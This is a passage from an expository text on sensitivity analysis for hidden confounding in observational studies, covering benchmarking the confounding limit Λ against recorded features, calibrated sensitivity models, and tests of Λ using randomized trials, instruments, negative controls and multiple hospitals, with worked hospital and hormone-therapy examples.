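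Linear regression has a similar summary, the robustness value. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that it is the smallest strength at which a confounder equally associated with treatment and outcome would reduce the estimate to zero. Readers can tell whether such a number is high only if many studies report one, so the inventors of the robustness value recommend reporting it routinely.

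### Better records can require a larger limit

Λ measures how much the hidden confounder adds to the features already recorded. A plausible value from an earlier study may therefore be wrong for a new one, and lowering Λ after recording more features can also be a mistake. James Robins, a biostatistician, showed that the required Λ can rise as hidden bias falls.

In the running example, suppose the 1,000 patients came from two hospitals, and 90% of the patients at hospital A were fit, compared with 10% at hospital B. Doctors at both hospitals treated 80% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones, as before.

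| Hospital | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 291 (79%) | 130 | 97 (75%) |
| B | 130 | 59 (45%) | 370 | 153 (41%) |

An analyst who records the hospital estimates an effect of +0.04 instead of +0.20. The true effect is −0.10, so the bias has fallen from 0.30 to 0.14. But frail patients at hospital A had treatment odds of 0.25, compared with 370 to 130, or 2.85, for the whole hospital. Λ must now be at least 11.4 for the model to hold, up from 4.

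### Benchmarking against recorded features

Benchmarking uses recorded features as stand-ins for hidden ones. Kallus and Zhou trace their version to Hsu and Small (2013). For the marginal sensitivity model, it has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of treatment from all the recorded features.
2. Leave out one feature and estimate the probabilities again.
3. Calculate the factor by which each person's odds changed, inverting factors below 1, and take the largest.
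4. Repeat for every feature, and compare the results with the critical value or use them to choose Λ.

In the example with two hospitals, leaving out the hospital changes each patient's probability of treatment from 0.74 or 0.26 to 0.5, which gives a benchmark of 2.85. Accounting for the hidden confounder, fitness, requires a limit of 11.4. The analyst would still learn from the benchmark that the remaining effect of +0.04 is sensitive to hidden confounding, because its critical value is below 1.2.

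Kallus and Zhou used 30 recorded features in the hormone-therapy data as benchmarks for hidden confounding. Leaving out a feature mostly changed the odds of treatment by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2, except for age and a few others that strongly predicted treatment. They conclude that an analyst who believes the hidden confounders are less informative than age should guard against confounding in this range.

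That conclusion probably understates the risk. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a Λ of 1.25, so even a limit of 1.2 does not cover the whole range. The range also describes only most of the women, but the model's limit must hold for all of them. Many of the 30 features overlap, such as the two measures of body mass index and the seven categories of daily smoking, so leaving out one of these changes little while the others remain.

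Analysts can reduce the overlap problem by leaving out groups of related features. Baitairian and colleagues recommend leaving out every combination of features as well as each feature alone, though 30 features have more than a billion combinations.

### How much the choice of feature matters

The survival study by Baitairian and colleagues shows how widely benchmarks can vary. Its two datasets are the breast cancer data and the records of critically ill patients that Tan used to study right heart catheterization. The critical values in the table are based on the estimated bounds and do not account for sampling error.

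| Dataset | Lowest benchmark | Median | Highest benchmark | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheterization, 5,735 patients | 1.07 (weakened immune system) | 1.63 | 35.6 (blood oxygen) | 1.2 |
| Breast cancer, 686 patients | 1.26 (tumour grade) | 2.03 | 2.75 (estrogen receptors) | 1.47 |

With Λ = 1.07, an analyst would conclude that catheterization lowers 30-day survival, but with Λ = 1.63 the sign of the effect is uncertain, and with Λ = 35.6 almost no policy would have a useful guarantee. Analysts usually choose the highest benchmark to be safe, but it can depend on very few features. Without blood oxygen, the highest benchmark for catheterization would be 19.5, and without the protein albumin as well, it would be 8.5.

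Taking the largest change over all patients also makes the benchmark depend on the sample size. Suppose half of the patients received treatment, and a normally distributed feature multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.65 for each standard deviation. The largest factor would be about 3.6 among 100 patients, 6.5 among 5,735 and 11.5 among a million, even though the feature influences treatment equally in all three datasets. Kallus and Zhou avoid this by using the bulk of the distribution of changes, but then the benchmark no longer matches a model that limits the change for even the most extreme patient.

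Estimation choices can also change the conclusion. An earlier analysis of the breast cancer data relied on a radiologist's opinion that any hidden confounding was probably weaker than the confounding from tumour size. That analysis estimated a benchmark of 1.17 for tumour size, while Baitairian and colleagues obtained 2.05 and attribute the difference to their use of cross-fitting. The critical value is 1.47, so if the radiologist is right, the apparent benefit of tamoxifen withstands hidden confounding under the first estimate but may not under the second.

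These benchmarks all measure only a feature's influence on treatment. A feature can have a large benchmark but cause little bias because it hardly affects the outcome. Hsu and Small's original method therefore uses one parameter for the hidden confounder's link to treatment and another for its link to the outcome. They draw a curve through the combinations at which a finding would no longer be statistically significant, then plot the recorded features on the same graph. If the hidden confounder resembles a feature below the curve, the finding remains significant.

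In studies that follow people over time, another possible benchmark is the confounding visible in the periods before treatment. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) suggests arguing that confounding after treatment is no stronger than this.

### Building the benchmark into the model

Benchmarking usually comes after the main analysis and treats the benchmark as exact. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, instead make it part of the assumption:

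$$\text{hidden confounding}\;\le\;k\times\text{measured confounding}.$$

When the multiple $k$, written Γ, equals 1, the hidden confounders matter at most as much as the chosen measure of recorded confounding. The analyst can report the bounds for several values of $k$, or the critical value of $k$ at which the conclusion fails.

The simplest of their three models measures confounding by its effect on the final estimate. Let ψ be the estimated effect with all recorded features and $\psi_{-j}$ the estimate without feature $j$. The true effect then lies within

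$$\psi\pm k\,M,\qquad M=\max_j|\psi-\psi_{-j}| .$$

In the example with two hospitals, the estimate is 0.20 without adjusting for the hospital and 0.04 after adjusting for it, so $M$ is 0.16. At $k=1$, the interval for the effect is −0.12 to +0.20, which includes the true value of −0.10. The critical value of $k$ is 0.25, so adjusting for a hidden confounder a quarter as important as the hospital could reduce the estimate to zero.

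Their other two models measure confounding differently:

- The odds-ratio model limits the same ratio as Rosenbaum's model. The multiple applies to the logarithm of the odds ratio, so going from $k=1$ to $k=2$ squares the allowed ratio. Measured confounding is again a maximum over people, which is hard to estimate, so they approximate it with a simpler model of the propensities.
- The outcome model limits the average squared difference between the mean potential outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same recorded features. Its benchmark is an average over groups of omitted features. The bounds printed in the 2024 version multiply the benchmark's square root by $k$, although the squared definition implies $\sqrt{k}$. As printed, they are too wide when $k$ is above 1 and too narrow when it is below 1.

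Because $M$ comes from the same data as ψ, the confidence interval should include its sampling error. McClean and colleagues show that including it can make a finding look more or less robust. With 1,000 patients in the hospital example, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.033, and treating $M$ as known would give both bounds that same standard error. At $k=1$, however, the upper bound is the estimate without the hospital, which has a standard error of 0.030. The lower bound is twice the estimate with the hospital minus the estimate without it, and its standard error is 0.045.

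McClean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can still abuse the choice of benchmark. On the logarithmic scale, the critical value of 1.2 in the catheterization data is 2.7 times the benchmark for a weakened immune system, 0.37 times the median benchmark and 0.05 times the benchmark for blood oxygen. An author who reported only the first comparison could make a fragile finding look solid. McClean and colleagues argue that putting the benchmark in the model at least encourages researchers to justify it.

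### Measured and hidden confounding need not be related

The more serious objection is that we may learn nothing about the hidden features from the recorded ones. If the only recorded feature in the running example were the patient's month of birth, leaving it out would barely change the estimate, so measured confounding would be close to zero. Even a large $k$ would then allow almost no hidden confounding, but fitness would still bias the estimate by 0.30.

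The proof at the start of this section also applies to benchmarks, because they are calculated from the records. Populations that produce the same records therefore have the same benchmarks. The five cases in the first table would have identical benchmarks, whether the true limit was 1 or infinite. A benchmark can support a value of Λ only when combined with a separate argument that the hidden confounders resemble the recorded ones.

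If researchers asked doctors what influences their decisions and recorded the main answers, the unrecorded influences are probably weaker than the recorded ones. Insurance claims omit most of what doctors notice, so there the unrecorded influences are more likely to be stronger. Baitairian and colleagues cite an argument by Cinelli and Hazlett that benchmarking can mislead even when the hidden confounder has exactly the same distribution as a recorded feature.

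The usual summary statistics also don't show when the resemblance fails. *Benchmarking the Unobserved* found that as a hidden confounder became stronger than the benchmark, every summary statistic moved in the direction that looks more reassuring.

Benchmarks are therefore better at casting doubt on a finding than at supporting it. In the catheterization data, 46 of the 55 coded features had benchmarks above the critical value of 1.2. Doctors plausibly also acted on something unrecorded that mattered as much as a typical recorded feature, so the apparent harm is fragile. If the critical value had been 40, above every benchmark, an unrecorded factor stronger than any recorded one could still have overturned the finding. An analyst needs evidence from outside these records, such as a randomized trial, to learn whether such a factor existed.

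## Testing the assumed limit with outside evidence

A randomized trial can provide evidence about Λ that observational records lack, because it estimates the treatment effect without hidden confounding. If the trial's effect lies outside the range that the observational data allow at a given Λ, that Λ is too small. Suppose a very large trial on patients like those in the running example finds the true effect, −0.10. The observational data allow effects from +0.04 to +0.33 at Λ = 1.5 and from −0.075 to +0.40 at Λ = 2, so the trial rules out both limits. The range first reaches −0.10 at Λ ≈ 2.12, so the trial cannot rule out any larger value.

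### The test step by step

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. For a given Λ, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose the population in which to compare the studies, either the trial's participants or the people in the observational study who resemble them.
2. Estimate the average effect $\hat\tau$ in that population from the trial. For the observational population, this means giving more weight to participants whose features are more common there than in the trial.
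3. Compute the lowest and highest average effects, $\hat\tau_\Lambda^-$ and $\hat\tau_\Lambda^+$, that the observational data allow in the same population.
4. Measure how far the trial's estimate lies inside each end of the range, in standard errors:

$$T^-=\frac{\hat\tau-\hat\tau_\Lambda^-}{\hat\sigma^-},\qquad T^+=\frac{\hat\tau_\Lambda^+-\hat\tau}{\hat\sigma^+}.$$

5. Reject Λ if either number is below −1.96, which keeps the error rate at 5% in large samples.

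The analyst finds a lower confidence limit on Λ by starting at Λ = 1 and raising the value in small steps until the test no longer rejects. Trying many values does not increase the error rate, because the limit can be too high only if the test rejects the true Λ, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

Allowing for sampling error reduces the lower limit. If the trial and the observational study each had 1,000 patients, and the trial estimated the effect at −0.10, the lower limit would be about 1.71 instead of 2.12.

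De Bartolomeis and colleagues flag an observational study as too confounded if the lower limit exceeds the critical value. They would flag the study in the example, since 1.71 exceeds 5/3. At the critical value, one end of the range is zero. When the limit and the critical value refer to the same population, rejecting the critical value therefore means that the trial's effect has the opposite sign from the observational estimate, by more than sampling error would explain.

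De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could reach the same verdict by comparing the two average effects directly. They see their method's advantage in subgroups, where the analyst can compare one lower limit from the whole trial with each subgroup's critical value, even if the trial has too few members of a subgroup to estimate its effect.

### What the test assumes

The test needs three assumptions:

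- **Effects carry over.** People with the same recorded features have the same average treatment effect in both studies.
- **The trial is sound.** Chance alone decides who gets the treatment.
- **The observational study covers the trial's population.** Every kind of person in the trial also appears in the observational records, though the reverse need not be true.

The first assumption is usually the hardest to defend. If the trial used a higher dose, for example, the two effects could differ without any hidden confounding, and the test would still reject small values of Λ.

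An analyst who assumes that average outcomes carry over, as well as effects, can learn more by checking each treatment arm separately. In the running example, the trial's recovery rate of 0.55 with treatment requires Λ to be at least 2, and its rate of 0.65 without treatment requires Λ to be at least 2.5. With a very large trial, the lower limit on Λ would then be 2.5 instead of 2.12.

### Results for hormone therapy

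De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, comparing its hormone trial with 33,511 women from the observational study. They counted events in the first seven years. They ran the analysis once including women who had already used hormones for up to 20 years and once excluding all earlier users.

| Outcome | Earlier users | Lower limit on Λ | Critical value | Flagged? |
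|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Included | 1.224 | 1.164 | Yes |
| Heart disease | Excluded | 1.009 | 1.017 | No |
| Stroke | Included | 1.207 | 1.172 | Yes |
| Stroke | Excluded | 1.052 | 1.017 | Yes |

Every lower limit in the table is above 1, so a test for any hidden confounding at all would have flagged all four analyses. The pattern fits Prentice and colleagues' conclusions about time since starting hormones, including the difference that remained for stroke.

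The one analysis that was not flagged is still weak evidence for a benefit. Its critical value of 1.017 means that a hidden factor could explain away the apparent effect by changing the odds of taking hormones by less than 2%. In Kallus and Zhou's benchmarks from the same programme, leaving out a single recorded feature often changed the odds by more than that. The analysis also avoided a flag only because two estimates differed by 0.008, and the rule ignores the sampling error in the critical value.

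The lower limits for the data with earlier users may not measure hidden confounding either. De Bartolomeis and colleagues treat time since starting as a hidden confounder. But the trial tested starting hormones, and continuing them after years of use is partly a different treatment, so the first assumption fails. The flag is a correct warning against using those records to decide who should start hormones, but 1.224 may be a poor measure of how strongly hidden factors influenced the choice.

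### Why the test can refute a limit but not certify one

The range of possible effects widens as Λ grows, so a range that contains the trial's effect at one value of Λ still contains that effect at every larger value. The test therefore cannot give an upper limit on hidden confounding, and passing it at Λ = 2 does not show that 2 is large enough.

A confounder that barely affects outcomes has little effect on the comparison. In the running example, fitness changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 4, but even a trial of unlimited size gives a lower limit of only 2.12 for that factor, because fitness predicts recovery only loosely. If fitness had no influence on recovery, the limit would stay at 1 however strongly fitness influenced treatment. The limit reaches the confounder's true strength only if the confounder causes as much bias as Λ allows.

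The simulations by De Bartolomeis and colleagues show the same pattern. When the true strength was 5, the test seldom rejected values just below 5, so the lower limits were rather loose. The limits were closer to 5 when the hidden factor was more strongly correlated with the outcome.

Biases can also cancel on average. Suppose there are two equally large groups:

| Group | Observational estimate | True effect |
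|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The averages agree, so the test accepts Λ = 1. But a policy learned from the observational estimates would treat only group A, lowering the average outcome by 0.05, whereas treating only group B would raise it by 0.10. Missing these errors in the group estimates is especially serious for policy learning, which depends on differences between groups.

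*Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this case. The analyst chooses a tolerance δ, the largest bias to allow in any subgroup. The test then checks whether corrections of at most δ could make the observational effects match the trial's results for every kind of person. If they can't, at least one subgroup has a bias larger than δ. The smallest δ that passes is a lower limit on the largest subgroup bias. Replacing δ with the range that a given Λ allows for each kind of person gives a subgroup version of the earlier test.

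In a simulation based on marketing emails, the biases in 12 subgroups roughly cancelled out, and the largest bias affected only 12% of the observational records. The subgroup test still rejected tolerances close to that largest bias. But when the search considered only linear corrections, the test also rejected tolerances that were large enough, so the set of possible corrections has to be flexible.

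In the Women's Health Initiative, the subgroup test put the largest bias in the heart disease estimates at 0.25 or more, while a test of the average effect found only 0.11. A bias of 0.32 would have been enough to explain away the apparent benefit for women aged 60 or younger and within ten years of menopause, so neither test flagged the study. (These figures cannot be plain differences in risk, because only about 2% of the women on hormones in the trial had a coronary event. Only their relative sizes are informative.)

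Neither test covers people unlike those in the trial. If a trial excluded patients over 75, hidden confounding among patients that old could be arbitrarily strong without affecting either test's result.

### Does an undetected influence on treatment matter?

A hidden factor that influences treatment but not outcomes does not bias the estimate of a policy's value, so failing to detect it is harmless. Raising Λ to allow for it would only make the policy more cautious.

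The same reasoning applies in part to fitness in the running example. Whether the bounds hold depends on how much the odds of treatment vary with the potential outcomes themselves. The odds differ from the group's overall odds by at most a factor of 2 when patients are split by whether they would recover with treatment, and by at most a factor of 2.5 when they are split by whether they would recover without it. Bounds calculated at Λ = 2.5 therefore contain the true value of every policy for this group, even though fitness changes the odds by a factor of 4.

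Even if a trial gives a low lower limit for Λ, a hidden confounder may still do harm. The trial might be too small to detect the bias, or biases might cancel out. A hidden factor unrelated to recovery could also affect a side effect that the policy should take into account. The limit is best used as a minimum for Λ, with a larger value wherever there is reason to suspect confounding that the trial could not reveal.

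### Using an instrument to choose Λ

Jin and colleagues chose Λ for the job-training data using the eligibility lottery as an instrument. For each applicant, they compared the lower bound based on the lottery with the one from the marginal sensitivity model. They then raised Λ until the model's bound was no higher than the lottery's for 80% of applicants. The result was Λ = 2.5 for worst-case improvement, where they compared bounds on the effect, and Λ = 4.5 for worst-case value, where they compared bounds on average outcomes.

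The rule makes the model about as conservative as the instrument, but it does not test Λ. The instrument's lower bound is a worst case, and the true effect may be well above it. In the running example, the duty roster gave a range of −0.22 to +0.38 for the effect, so the same rule would give Λ ≈ 3.3, even though the estimate at Λ = 1, +0.20, is well inside that range. The 80% threshold is also a choice, and a stricter threshold would give a larger Λ. Jin and colleagues accept that choosing Λ may still require knowledge of the application.

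The roster can rule out small values of Λ in another way. Among treated patients, 66% recovered under the doctor who favours treatment and 80% under the other doctor. Without hidden confounding, each figure would estimate the recovery rate if all of that doctor's patients were treated. If the roster is a valid instrument, that rate is the same for both doctors' patients, so the gap is evidence of hidden confounding. The two doctors' ranges for this rate first overlap when Λ reaches about 1.7, so, ignoring sampling error, Λ must be at least that large among patients who see the same doctor.

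All of this depends on the instrument being valid. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* stresses that anyone who uses such bounds also adopts the assumptions behind them. If winning the lottery affected earnings other than through training, both the bounds and the chosen Λ could be wrong.

### Outcomes that the treatment cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the treatment's hidden confounders. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) gives the example of infection within ten days of vaccination, before the vaccine has had time to work. If vaccinated people already have fewer infections by then, they probably differed from unvaccinated people in their exposure or behaviour. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) states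 the rule that if the treatment still shows a clear effect on the control after adjusting for the recorded features, there is hidden confounding.

Because the true effect on the control is zero, the control works like a trial whose result is known. Any Λ at which the range for the control excludes zero is too small. Suppose half of a group received the vaccine, and by day ten 0.8% of the vaccinated and 1% of the unvaccinated had caught the infection. Apart from sampling error, Λ must then be at least 1.25.

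Applying this limit to the outcome of interest assumes that the same hidden factors affect both that outcome and the control outcome. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021) calls controls that meet this assumption "bias-comparable". For example, early infections may reflect how cautious people are but reveal little about an unrecorded illness that makes later infections more severe. Finding no apparent effect on the control therefore does not show that the main estimate is unconfounded.

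### Comparing several observational studies

Records from many hospitals or regions can reveal hidden confounding even without a trial. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, test whether one patient's treatment helps predict another patient's outcome at the same hospital, after accounting for the second patient's treatment and both patients' recorded features. Under their assumptions, it should help only if there is hidden confounding.

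The two-hospital example from the previous section shows why it might. More of Hospital A's patients were fit, so its doctors treated more people and its patients recovered more often. If one patient was treated, the hospital is more likely to be A, so another patient there is more likely to have been fit. A real test would need many hospitals, because with two the pattern could be a coincidence.

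The method assumes that the same causal relationships hold at every hospital, and that how common the hidden factor is, how doctors choose treatments and how patients respond vary independently of one another across hospitals. It also assumes that separate influences do not cancel exactly. It would falsely indicate a hidden confounder if hospitals that treated more people also gave better care in other ways, and it could miss a confounder that was equally common at every hospital.

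In simulations, the method detected hidden confounding in most cases, especially when the bias was large. Unlike simpler comparisons between hospitals, it allows the treatment effect to vary. But it detects only the presence of confounding, so it can show that Λ = 1 is wrong but can't be used to choose a better value.

Sometimes another study has measured the missing factor. *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (2017) compared siblings to estimate the returns to education, and used other research on the bias from ability to judge how much confounding was plausible. The finding withstood a typical bias of up to about 1.22, where 1 means no bias, and the plausible value was 1.1. This comparison assumes that ability influenced education about as strongly among the siblings as in the other research.

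A noisy measurement of the hidden factor may remove the need for Λ. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) uses such a measurement to bound treatment effects. Instead of a limit on confounding, the bounds rely on assumptions about how the measurement relates to the hidden factor, the treatment and the outcome.

### When a small trial is worth more than a better Λ

Tests based on trials, instruments or negative controls can only raise the minimum value of Λ. They can therefore show that a policy lacks the guarantee it seemed to have, but they cannot justify treating anyone whom a cautious policy leaves untreated. That would require either direct evidence about the treatment's effect or a smaller Λ, which an analyst can defend only with knowledge of how people came to be treated.

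In the earlier two-group example, the critical values for treating were 5/3 in the first group and 5 in the second. Suppose experts agree that Λ is between 2 and 4. Treatment is then certain to help the second group, but its effect on the first group is uncertain at every plausible value. Learning the exact Λ would not change the policy that maximizes worst-case improvement, but a trial in the first group could. If the experts' range were 1.3 to 2 instead, interviews with the doctors might be enough to rule out values above 5/3.

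The trial doesn't need to include the second group, so it can be fairly small. It would need about 750 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect of −0.10 in the first group. If the effect were +0.20, about 180 would be enough. Keeping the baseline when the effect is +0.20 would mean 2,000 fewer recoveries among the next 10,000 patients, so the trial would be worthwhile unless it were very expensive or the policy applied to few people. An effect near zero would take many thousands of patients to detect, but a wrong decision would then matter little for each person.

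Rare outcomes can make even a targeted trial impractical. In the Women's Health Initiative, the younger women who might have benefited most from hormones had too few cardiac events to show clearly whether they did. De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that a trial in younger women alone would have cost too much and taken many years. In such cases, a better-supported Λ may be the only practical improvement.

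Several methods use existing evidence to design experiments, but they have different aims:

- Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, choose the experiments that guarantee the largest reduction in the width of the bounds, within a budget. In one example, they bound the share of people who would have a good outcome only if treated. The range has a width of 0.6 before any experiment. Measuring outcomes under either treatment or no treatment guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and measuring both guarantees 0.4.
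- Rosenman and Owen (2021), in *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies*, use the marginal sensitivity model to decide how many people from each group to assign to each arm. They aim for precise effect estimates and expect only modest gains in efficiency.
- Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025), in *Learning What to Learn*, choose which experiments to run, and how large to make them, when researchers will combine the results with possibly biased observational estimates. Their method balances bias against sampling error without requiring a limit on the bias.
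- *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) chooses how many people to enrol from each group so as to minimize the worst-case expected regret of the resulting decision.

The last aim is closest to a policy learner's. An experiment that narrows an effect's range from [+0.05, +0.50] to [+0.20, +0.30] is informative but does not change whom to treat. One that raises a lower bound from −0.02 to +0.02 may narrow the range less and still change the decision.

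*How Much to Experiment?* (2026) shows that worst-case regret may give no guidance on the size of the trial without a sufficiently strong limit on the magnitude of the effect, and that the recommended sample can change substantially with the limit. Observational bounds could supply this limit. In the running example, the effect is at most 0.40 in magnitude at Λ = 2 and at most 0.60 under Manski's bounds. A planner could calculate the trial's size with each limit to see how much it depends on the assumed confounding.

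A targeted trial can also provide a new lower limit on Λ for the group it studied. Applying that limit to other groups assumes that hidden factors influenced their treatment about as strongly, which is doubtful if different doctors treated them.
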